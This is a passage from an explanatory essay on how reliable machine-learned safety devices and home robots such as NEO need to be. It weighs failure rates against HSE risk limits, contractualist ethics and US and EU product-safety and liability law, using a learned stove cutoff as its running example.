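The newest models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Their separate safety score is still an average, however:

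safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with major violations in 1%. A home robot would need a scale that gives far more weight to the worst outcomes, since this one counts them only four times as much as trivial ones.

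None of these tasks required a model to move anything, and tasks in a home could be easier or harder. But the evidence so far gives no reason to assume that a more capable language model will make a robot dependable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person approves its actions, but is unacceptable if it acts without approval.

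### Robots on sale in late 2026

The makers of the first humanoid home robots also rely on people. NEO, from 1X Technologies, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026 and would not be fully autonomous at first. On 25 October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

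Accounts of what NEO does by itself differ. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says that it can open a door but probably needs help with anything that takes more than 30 seconds. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* says that it ships able to do a number of common chores, and that a 1X employee can take over for the rest. SlashGear adds that the robot completed no tasks on its own when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with it in October 2025. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has promised that NEO will do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but that it still lacks reliable autonomy.

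BGR reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, like the maker of NEO, has told customers to expect remote operation for most tasks.

NEO's synthetic tendons limit the force that it can exert by accident, and 1X lets operators take over only at the owner's request and lets owners set no-go zones. SlashGear mentions the zones in connection with privacy, but a zone around the stove would also be a sensible precaution if it applies when the robot acts on its own. Even with the force limit, NEO can lift about 70 kg. The National Academies committee gives the example of a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. A home robot could make the same mistake with a child under a blanket.

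Stopping is also less safe for a humanoid than for a stove. NEO weighs about 30 kg, and a robot on two legs may fall over if it loses power or control. SlashGear reports that a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently because its operator had disconnected. A robot that stops while carrying a pan of hot oil has no safe state until someone takes the pan.

A remote operator can recognise many hazards that a model would miss, but this safeguard may weaken as the robots improve. The National Academies committee cites evidence that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and one person supervises more robots. A company that wants to sell many robots has a reason to assign more of them to each operator.

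Injury records for NEO can cover only a short period, because deliveries to homes were not due until late 2026. If 1,000 robots worked two hours a day for 90 days and hurt nobody, they would log 180,000 hours without an injury. By the zero-failure bound, the injury rate could still be as high as one per 60,000 hours. At that rate, a million robots working two hours a day would cause about 12,000 injuries a year. If operators had steered the robots for most of the 180,000 hours, the bound would apply mainly to robots under human control.

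Self-driving cars have a longer record than home robots. The cars' makers have had to report all crashes to the US road safety regulator since 2021, and the National Academies committee counts more than 3,000 reports. A comparable record for home robots would need to include hours of use and whether the robot or an operator was in control when somebody got hurt.

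## Whether a small failure rate is acceptable

An injury record can show how often a device harms people, but not whether that rate is acceptable. One way to decide is to compare the total harm with and without the device. Another is to limit the risk to any one person and still require every reasonable precaution when the risk is below that limit. A third, from moral philosophy, is to consider whether anyone exposed to the risk could reasonably object to it.

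### Comparing the device with what it replaces

On the expected-harm view, a device is acceptable if it leaves less harm than the alternative. The million cooktops with a 1% miss rate leave 40 missed hazards a year instead of 4,000, so keeping them off the market because of the 40 would mean accepting 3,960 more. A kitchen fire is just as bad whether or not a computer failed to prevent it. The textbook chapter *Safety* applies a similar standard to delivery robots on pavements, which may be safe enough despite occasional accidents if the developer can show that accidents are rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause.

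The result depends on the alternative. If a simple thermostat would leave only 10 missed hazards a year, choosing the learned rule means 30 more. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warned its inspectors about this kind of choice in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since withdrawn. Inspectors had to judge every option against the same baseline and could not accept a much cheaper option that protected people less.

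The manufacturer might reply that a thermostat interrupts more cooking than the learned rule does. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as an interrupted meal, 30 extra misses are as bad as 300,000 interrupted meals. The learned rule would then do less harm overall if the thermostat interrupted at least one more meal in about every 1,300.

The manufacturer could also install both the learned rule and the thermostat. The rule would then prevent at most the 10 hazards that the thermostat misses, which justifies no more than 100,000 interrupted meals a year. A rule that interrupts one safe session in 1,000 would interrupt about 400,000 meals a year, so it would be worth having only in a stove without a thermostat.

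### When people watch the stove less

This comparison assumes that people behave the same way with the device as without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested that assumption in a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had none. Those without it did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

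The size of the effect at home is uncertain because a kitchen differs from a cockpit. But the CPSC survey of alarms found that people trust household safety devices that don't work. The National Academies committee warns that people may presume a machine-learning system performs well until it visibly fails, and recommends public education to prevent overconfidence.

Let *H* be the number of hazards a year, *s* the share that a person catches in time and *m* the device's miss rate. If the person and the device fail independently, then

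fires = *H* × *m* × (1 − *s*)

Without a device, *m* is 1, and the table assumes that cooks catch half of all hazards. With the device, they may leave the stove more often, so that hazards double and they catch only 10%.

| Device | Fires if behaviour stays the same | Fires if people rely on the device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – |
| 1% miss rate | 20 | 72 |
| 30% miss rate | 600 | 2,160 |

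At a miss rate of 1%, reliance on the device more than triples the number of fires, but the device still prevents most fires. At 30%, reliance makes having the device worse than having none. Reliance is therefore most dangerous when the manufacturer has greatly underestimated the miss rate.

### Limits on individual risk

A large total benefit can hide an intolerable risk to a few people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out a framework to address this. The idea of a "tolerable" risk came from nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable for workers and the public.

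The framework classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups. A risk between these limits is tolerable if the people responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.

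HSE chose this mixture because each part has a weakness. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to an individual. Giving everyone a right to a fixed level of protection can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost. HSE justifies the lower limit by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

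These limits apply to deaths, so a manufacturer cannot compare an ignition rate with them directly. It first has to calculate

individual risk of death = (fires a year / people exposed) × deaths per fire

The American figures of 172,900 home cooking fires and 550 deaths a year imply about one death per 314 fires. With 2.5 people per household, a million cooktops expose 2.5 million people. If every missed hazard becomes a fire, the results are:

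| Cooktop | Fires a year | Expected deaths a year | Risk per person per year | HSE region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 4,000 | 12.7 | 1 in 200,000 | Tolerable |
| Learned rule, 30% miss rate | 1,200 | 3.8 | 1 in 650,000 | Tolerable |
| Learned rule, 1% miss rate | 40 | 0.13 | 1 in 20 million | Broadly acceptable |
| Thermostat | 10 | 0.03 | 1 in 79 million | Broadly acceptable |

The conversion is rough. Official statistics omit many small fires, so the true number of deaths per fire may be lower. It may be higher for the fires that a device misses, if these tend to start while everyone is asleep. The limits are guidelines for risks from work activities, so they apply to a stove only by analogy. A household also has many appliances, and thirty that each carry a risk of 1 in a million would together carry a risk of about 1 in 33,000.

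Even without any device, the risk from a cooktop is well below the upper limit, which would take nearly 80,000 fires a year to reach. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits "rarely bite", so the duty to keep reducing the risk matters more in practice.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable with a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Whoever is responsible for the risk must take the precaution unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to prevent five people from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not.

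Suppose that adding a thermostat to each of the million cooktops costs $20 and prevents 30 fires a year for ten years, or 300 fires and about one death. If a fire causes $20,000 of damage on average and society values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is about $15.5 million and the cost is $20 million. The thermostat would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE's test would probably still require it, because a cost 1.3 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. At $200 per cooktop, the cost would be 13 times the benefit, and the manufacturer would have a much better case for leaving the thermostat out. HSE sets no fixed ratio but allows a greater disproportion when the initial risk is larger.

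Most such decisions follow established good practice. A new technology may not have any established practice, in which case HSE expects a fresh comparison of the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. HSE also stresses that a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable can still sometimes cause harm. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

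### What a person could reasonably reject

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Objections are weighed one person at a time, so small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave burden on one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong because his objection is much stronger than any one of theirs.

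Nobody knows in advance whom a rare appliance failure will kill. Ex ante contractualists judge the risk by each person's prospects beforehand, so they discount a possible death according to how unlikely it is for that person. Ex post contractualists judge the risk by the expected outcome, so if somebody will almost certainly die, they give that person's objection full weight, whoever it turns out to be.

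*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes this example and then challenges it.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg | 0 |
| 2 | Gives each child an independent 0.1% chance of no protection | 1,000 |
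| 3 | Gives no protection to 1,000 identified children with a certain genotype | 1,000 |

Vaccine 1 leaves every child alive but with a paralysed leg, while Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1, because under Vaccine 2 some child will almost certainly die. Frick chooses Vaccine 2, because it gives each child better prospects. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. He rejects Vaccine 3, because identified children would face certain death and their objections would not be discounted for improbability.

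A stove guard with a relay that sticks at random is like Vaccine 2. A learned rule that misses every fire in one type of pan is more like Vaccine 3, except that the manufacturer usually does not know which pan. Rüger considers a similar case, in which doctors have tested the children but lost the results. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 0.1% chance of being unprotected, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. Rüger objects that the 1,000 unprotected children are still certain to die.

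The ex ante view seems to give manufacturers a reason not to look for flaws, because a flawed learned rule might be acceptable until a test showed which households it fails. Frick limits this problem by excusing ignorance only when finding out would take more than anyone could reasonably expect. A manufacturer that could find the flaw by burning oil in a few more pans would therefore not be excused.

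Rüger illustrates the objection with a hypothetical case of 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot through the one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes and disfigure the people inside, leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists would save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view then permits the killing. Rüger argues that this lets many small benefits outweigh a life, which contractualists wanted to rule out.

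The ex post view has the opposite problem of forbidding too much. Endörfer discusses an aeroplane that drops debris on a farmer who never flies. If enough people live under flight paths, such an injury is foreseeable, so the ex post view seems to prohibit air travel. It might also prohibit ordinary electrical appliances, which Endörfer mentions as an everyday fire risk.

Some philosophers look for a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting an objection only for objective chance, not for ignorance. This distinction suits learned rules well, because whether a household will ever forget a pan may be partly chance, but whether the rule recognises that pan is already settled. The manufacturer's ignorance would therefore not weaken the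 household's objection. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that ex ante contractualism works only in a few stylised cases that seldom occur in real life.

### A child or guest who did not choose the device

A child who lives with a learned stove guard did not choose it, but the guard usually lowers the child's risk of dying in a fire. The child therefore has no strong objection on either contractualist view unless a better safeguard was readily available. The expected-harm view leads to the same conclusion, because it counts a child's death whether or not the child had a choice.

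When a home robot carries hot pans, the owner gets most of the convenience and a toddler may get only the risk. Endörfer focuses on cases like this, in which one group benefits and another only bears risk. On the ex ante view, the toddler's objection is weak if the risk is small enough. The expected-harm view also allows the robot if the owner's benefit is large enough.

HSE's risk limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and a child at home is more like a member of the public than a worker. But the limit gives guests little protection because it applies to each person's risk over a year. A guest who is present for two of a household's 400 cooking sessions a year could stay within the limit even if the stove were 200 times as dangerous as the limit allows for a resident who is present at all of them. Many guests visit many homes, so their combined risk could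 still be substantial.

Compensation could make such risks easier to justify, but Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot support enough of it. If an injured person's objection counted for only a millionth of its full weight before the injury, the view seems to support only a millionth of full compensation, which Endörfer considers callous. The ex post view can require compensation for the injury the person actually suffers. Money still compensates poorly for a death, so a family could reasonably ask for precautions first.

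### A failure concentrated in one group

Suppose the rule's 1% miss rate comes entirely from the 1% of households that own a type of pan it cannot recognise. With the same reliance as before, there are 72 fires a year instead of 2,000, but all 72 occur in these 10,000 households. They would have had 20 fires without the device, so it makes them more than three times as likely to have a fire, even though it makes all the other households safer.

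On the expected-harm view, the device is acceptable if the only alternative is no device, because total expected harm falls by 1,928. The average risk of death also looks tiny, but for the affected group it is about 1 in 110,000 a year, nine times HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk.

HSE has faced a similar problem with gas appliances. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from gas averaged 1 in 1.51 million a year across Britain, below the broadly acceptable limit. But some landlords avoided simple safety checks, which put tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity because it considered this concern more important than the low average risk. A stove maker that found the problem pan could likewise warn the owners, fix the rule or add a thermostat, and most versions of contractualism would require it to act.

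The choice is harder when protecting one group puts another at greater risk. In the earlier example, worst-group training selected a rule that missed fewer gas fires but 12 more fires a year in total. The other rule therefore has lower expected harm. Ex ante contractualism still supports the selected rule, because it lowers a gas household's chance of a miss by 24 percentage points and raises an electric household's by only three.

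John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines the same tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He concludes that ex ante contractualism explains many intuitions about such cases but perhaps not all. Frick accepts a limit. In one of his examples, rescuing a trapped miner uses money that could have cut future miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. He would rescue the miner if the money could protect 100 others, saving about two lives, but not if it could protect 1,000, saving about 20. An extra 12 fires a year, or about one death in 26 years, seems a small enough harm to accept for protecting the gas households, but an extra 1,000 fires a year would not.

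### A convenience feature that adds risk

The cooktop from the Basque Country raises the heat when it detects oil in a pan. Such a feature saves time but prevents no fires. Suppose it saves ten seconds in each cooking session and causes ten extra fires a year across a million cooktops. It would then save about 1.1 million hours a year, or 110,000 hours for each extra fire. Under the expected-harm view, the feature is acceptable if an average fire, including its share of deaths and injuries, is less bad than losing those 110,000 hours ten seconds at a time.

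The added risk of death is about 1 in 79 million per person per year, far below HSE's lower limit. HSE's approach would still require a cheap precaution, such as raising the heat only while someone is standing at the stove. Looking for such precautions seems the most useful test for convenience features, because it shows whether people can have the convenience without the risk.

If no such precaution exists, the two contractualist views may disagree. On the ex ante view, such a small risk is easy to justify even to someone who gains very little. On the ex post view, a foreseeable death outweighs any number of ten-second savings. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when the expected number of victims reaches about one. A million cooktops with the feature would cause about 0.3 deaths in ten years, and ten million would cause about three. The ex post view could therefore permit the feature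 in a small fleet and forbid it in a large one, although the risk in each kitchen is the same. One defence of this difference is that a manufacturer with ten million customers can spread the cost of a better design more widely.

### Whether people demand more safety from machines

Surveys suggest that people want machines to be safer than humans doing the same job. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) used 499 people's answers about traffic risks to estimate that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to find the risk tolerable. For broad acceptance, half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic. Answers about cars may not apply to stoves, and people may accept more risk when they buy something than when they answer a survey.

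People also quickly lose confidence in a machine when they see it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Participants who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. A household whose stove guard shuts off the heat while someone is cooking a steak might similarly go back to relying on a forgetful cook. People may still rely too much on a device that rarely fails, because they seldom see its errors.

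Such attitudes may be rational. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* notes that people fear some causes of death much more than others, though it does not compare machines with humans. British government guidance, *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, recommends finding out what concerns people and why, alongside cost-benefit analysis. But a very strict standard can also lead to deaths. If a regulator accepted only devices that prevent at least four fifths of fires, it would reject one that prevents half. With 4,000 fires a year and nothing better available, rejecting that device would allow 2,000 preventable fires a year.

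The better reason to demand more from a learned device is uncertainty about its miss rate. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of waiting for accidents. Suppose tests suggest that a stove guard misses 20% of hazards. Even if it actually missed all of them, it would be no worse than no device, provided that people watched the stove as carefully as before.

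## What product-safety and liability law requires

Suppose a host forgets a pan of oil on one of the million cooktops. The learned cutoff, which catches 99% of such hazards, fails to cut the power, and the fire burns a dinner guest. Product-safety law determines whether the manufacturer may keep selling the cooktop and whether it must repair those already in people's kitchens. Liability law determines whether the guest receives compensation. Neither the United States nor the European Union sets a general miss rate below which a manufacturer has met its obligations under these laws, so much depends on how severe the harm is and what the manufacturer could have done about it.

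### Recalls in the United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a manufacturer to warn the public about a "substantial product hazard" and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. Under the agency's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a defect is such a hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The agency considers four factors, any one of which could be enough. The table applies them to a cutoff whose misses all involve one type of pan.

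| Factor | What the agency considers | The learned cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of defect | Where the defect comes from and when it appears | In every unit, whenever someone forgets that type of pan |
| Number of products | How many the firm sold and how many people still have | One million |
| Severity of the risk | How serious or how likely an injury is | Burns or death, but rarely |
| Other considerations | Anything else that is relevant | The cutoff stops far more fires than it misses |

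A risk counts as severe if the possible injury is serious or likely. A failure that could kill someone can therefore be a severe risk even if it hardly ever happens or only one product is defective.

The CPSC does not need to wait for an injury. One of its examples of a defect is a power tool sold without adequate warnings, even though no injuries have been reported. A record without injuries is also weak evidence that a rare failure is harmless. If all 40 hazards that the fleet misses in a year became fires, and one in 314 of those fires killed someone, there would still be an 88% chance of no deaths in the first year. Nest's recall of its smoke alarms without a reported injury fits the same factors, because every unit had the flaw and a late alarm can be fatal. Injuries matter more when the CPSC seeks a fine. The penalty factors in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) include whether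 anyone was injured, how severe the risk is, and how many defective products there are.

All this assumes that a defect caused the miss. The agency's closest example is a garage exhaust fan whose maker advertises that it switches on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level. A fan that fails to do so is defective even if nobody knows why, because people rely on it. People would rely on a cutoff advertised as preventing fires in the same way, and the agency would not have to explain the neural network's mistake. But the fan seems to fail whenever someone needs it, while the cutoff fails one time in 100.

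A knife can injure people, but it is not defective, because it has to be sharp to be useful. Some missed hazards are similar, since a cutoff sensitive enough to catch every fire might interrupt nearly every meal. That argument is much weaker for a pan that the developer left out of the training data, because missing fires in that pan doesn't make the cutoff more useful. The agency considers a kite defective if it is made of a material that conducts electricity and could touch a power line, even though the material makes the kite more beautiful. A cooktop that raises the heat under unattended oil to save a few seconds seems closer to the kite than to the knife.

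### The duty to report

A manufacturer must inform the CPSC immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The firm should not wait until it is certain or until someone gets hurt, and it can report without admitting a defect. The agency urges firms to report when in doubt.

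Test reports, customer complaints and quality-control data can all trigger the duty to report. The agency also assumes a firm knows what it would have learned by investigating complaints with due care. If a laboratory test shows that the cutoff fails repeatedly with a popular pan, the manufacturer would probably have to report it even if no customer has had a fire. It also could not safely ignore several complaints about the same pan.

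An ordinary recall could increase the danger. If the manufacturer switched off every cutoff while it worked on a better rule, the fleet would miss 4,000 hazards a year instead of 40, or about 11 more each day. A better remedy would be to leave the cutoff on, warn owners about the pan and send out an update.

### The CPSC on machine learning

The CPSC staff report *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) proposed a framework for evaluating the safety of learned products, but its cover page states that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it. The agency had also hired a chief technologist and set up a working group on the subject, according to Crowell's *CPSC Publishes Report on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2021). According to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Report Outlines Steps for AI/ML Safety Reviews* (2022), the chief technologist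 proposed a four-step risk assessment in August 2022 that starts by identifying which products contain machine learning and then assesses what the machine learning can do.

At a trade show in January 2024, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, then chair of the CPSC, discussed the difficulty of applying a 1972 statute, which Congress last amended in 2008, to products that keep changing. ETCentric's *CES* (2024) reports that he said the agency was doing a lot of good work with the statute.

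More recent announcements concern the agency's own use of AI. In September 2025, Peter Feldman and Brian Lorenze, then the acting head and executive director, described plans to look for injury trends in social media and online reviews, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Signals Shift to AI Driven Product Safety Oversight* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Modernizes with AI, Raising New Compliance Risks* also lists import records as a source. An undated CPSC strategy covers the agency's own uses of AI, such as hazard identification and import surveillance.

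None of these announcements sets a safety standard specific to learned cutoffs, so the general rules on defects and reporting still apply. The new surveillance might help find a flaw that affects few households, if owners write about it. It would be less useful when the cutoff misses a hazard but the cook returns in time to prevent harm, because the cook may never realise that the cutoff should have acted.

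### The guest's claim in an American court

A recall does not compensate the guest, and the CPSC's definition of a defect applies only under the agency's own statute. The guest would normally sue under state law. Many states use a risk-utility test for defective designs, which weighs the risk of a design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Under the American Law Institute's version, in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

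The guest would usually claim that the cutoff was defectively designed, not defectively manufactured, because the unit that missed the fire ran the software its maker intended. The manufacturer could show that the cutoff prevents 99% of fires, which would help its defense but not settle the case. The court would compare the cooktop with a feasible alternative, such as the same cooktop with a thermostat added.

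In the earlier example, adding a thermostat prevented about $15.50 of harm per cooktop over ten years. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, leaving out a $10 thermostat would be a defect and leaving out a $20 one would not. Under the risk-utility test, however, courts can also consider how the thermostat would affect the cooktop's usefulness, and a jury may not reason in dollars. The guest would also need to show that the thermostat would have prevented or reduced this injury.

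Courts in some states instead consider, in at least some cases, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test could help a guest hurt by a cooktop advertised as preventing fires. Under either test, the guest generally has to prove the defect, which may require the manufacturer's test records and an expert who can interpret them.

### European safety rules

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, allows only safe consumer products on the market. A product can count as safe if its risks are the minimum compatible with its use, acceptable, and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. The safety assessment must include the product's evolving, learning and predictive functions where the nature of the product requires it. The regulation mainly covers risks that more specific laws do not, and the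 Low Voltage Directive already covers most safety risks of a mains-powered cooktop.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio rules cover them. Ordinary cooktops and toasters are therefore excluded, but electrically operated furniture is covered. It is less clear whether a humanoid robot that does chores is a household appliance.

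The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. To count as high-risk, an AI system inside a product must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's first annex, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for such products to 2 August 2028. The table shows how the rules affect some household devices.

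| Learned safety function in | Main product law | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cooktop | Low-voltage rules | No, because this law is not on the list |
| Electric cooktop with Wi-Fi | Radio-equipment rules | Normally not |
| Gas cooktop | Gas-appliance rules | Yes |
| Smoke alarm without a radio | Construction-product rules | No, because this law is not on the list |
| Home robot, if it counts as machinery | Machinery rules | Equivalent requirements are due through machinery law |

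The Wi-Fi cooktop is normally not classified as high-risk under the AI Act because of an addition made in July 2026. A product does not meet the second condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The amendment also moved machinery out of the part of the list to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly, which removes those technical obligations, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

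The classification is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on existing product laws and their assessment procedures, not on how often or how badly a cutoff fails. The same machine-learned cutoff could be high-risk on a gas burner but not on an electric one, although either burner can set a pan of oil on fire.

The amendment also clarified what counts as a safety component. A cutoff qualifies because its purpose is to prevent harm. A learned rule that decides when a cake in a gas oven is done serves only convenience, but it also qualifies if its failure would endanger someone. A manufacturer whose oven has a separate hardware limiter would have a good argument that such a failure would not endanger anyone.

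High-risk status brings requirements such as risk management and training-data quality, but it does not set a fixed miss rate. Manufacturers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline unless they significantly change its design. A manufacturer that retrains its cutoff after August 2028 will have to consider whether the new version counts as such a change. If retraining ended the exemption, some manufacturers might delay an improvement that would prevent fires.

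### The guest's claim in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left out products first sold on that day. The guest can claim without having bought the cooktop or showing that the manufacturer was careless. The claim can cover injury and damage to the guest's private property, and the manufacturer cannot limit its liability by contract.

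Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the cooktop or on a distant server. If another company supplied the learned rule as a component, the guest can generally claim the full amount from either company. A language model's advice is harder to classify because information, unlike software, is not a product. In a case like Alexa's penny challenge, a court would have to decide whether an injury came from defective software or from bad information.

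Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An individual's personal expectations do not matter. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to prevent it. The directive's explanatory recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a stove cutoff seems to fit equally well.

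Failure to prevent damage is one of several circumstances that determine whether a product is defective, so a single missed fire does not automatically make the cutoff defective. The guest would have a strong case if the cutoff missed every fire in a common type of pan, and a weak one if the oil ignited too quickly for any reasonable cutoff to prevent the fire. A notice on the box that the device misses 1% of hazards would not be enough to protect the manufacturer, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Releasing a better rule later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

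### Proving what went wrong

The guest still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or the cooktop's logs. The court presumes that the cooktop is defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the cooktop breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A guest could argue that a fire that starts despite a working cutoff is just as obvious a malfunction, but the manufacturer would reply that nobody expects the device to stop every fire.

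A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, and the recitals list machine learning as a possible reason. The guest then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the injury, and does not have to explain how the neural network works. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and test records that include the pan in question would help it do so.

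### Defences and later updates

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If a laboratory could have found the flaw by heating oil in a particular pan, the defence would probably fail, even if the manufacturer never thought to test that pan. The difficulty of proving a very low miss rate is therefore a weak excuse for missing a flaw that a few test fires would have revealed.

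Normally, a manufacturer is also not liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, including an update or a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it if a cooktop detects butter fires when sold but misses them after a bad update. The same applies to a rule that keeps learning in the customer's kitchen, because a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

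Under the directive, the host's forgetfulness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the guest, because a third party's conduct is not a ground for reduction. The injured person's fault can be, so if the guest had put the oil on the stove and then left, the manufacturer could ask for a reduction. It could not simply dismiss the guest's lapse as misuse, since the foreseeable use of a product includes lapses of concentration, and the cutoff is designed to protect against forgotten pans.

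EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the guest would sue under that law. Countries generally may not offer more or less protection than the directive does. However, national law determines whether the guest can recover money for pain and suffering, and a country may remove the defence for undiscoverable defects, at least for some products.

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the cooktop was placed on the market, unless the guest has already started proceedings. An ordinary software update does not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does. Retraining can count as a substantial modification if it increases the risk and changes how the cooktop performs in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A guest burned in the twelfth year by a cooktop that was never substantially modified would usually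 be too late to claim under the directive, even if the learned rule had been flawed from the beginning.
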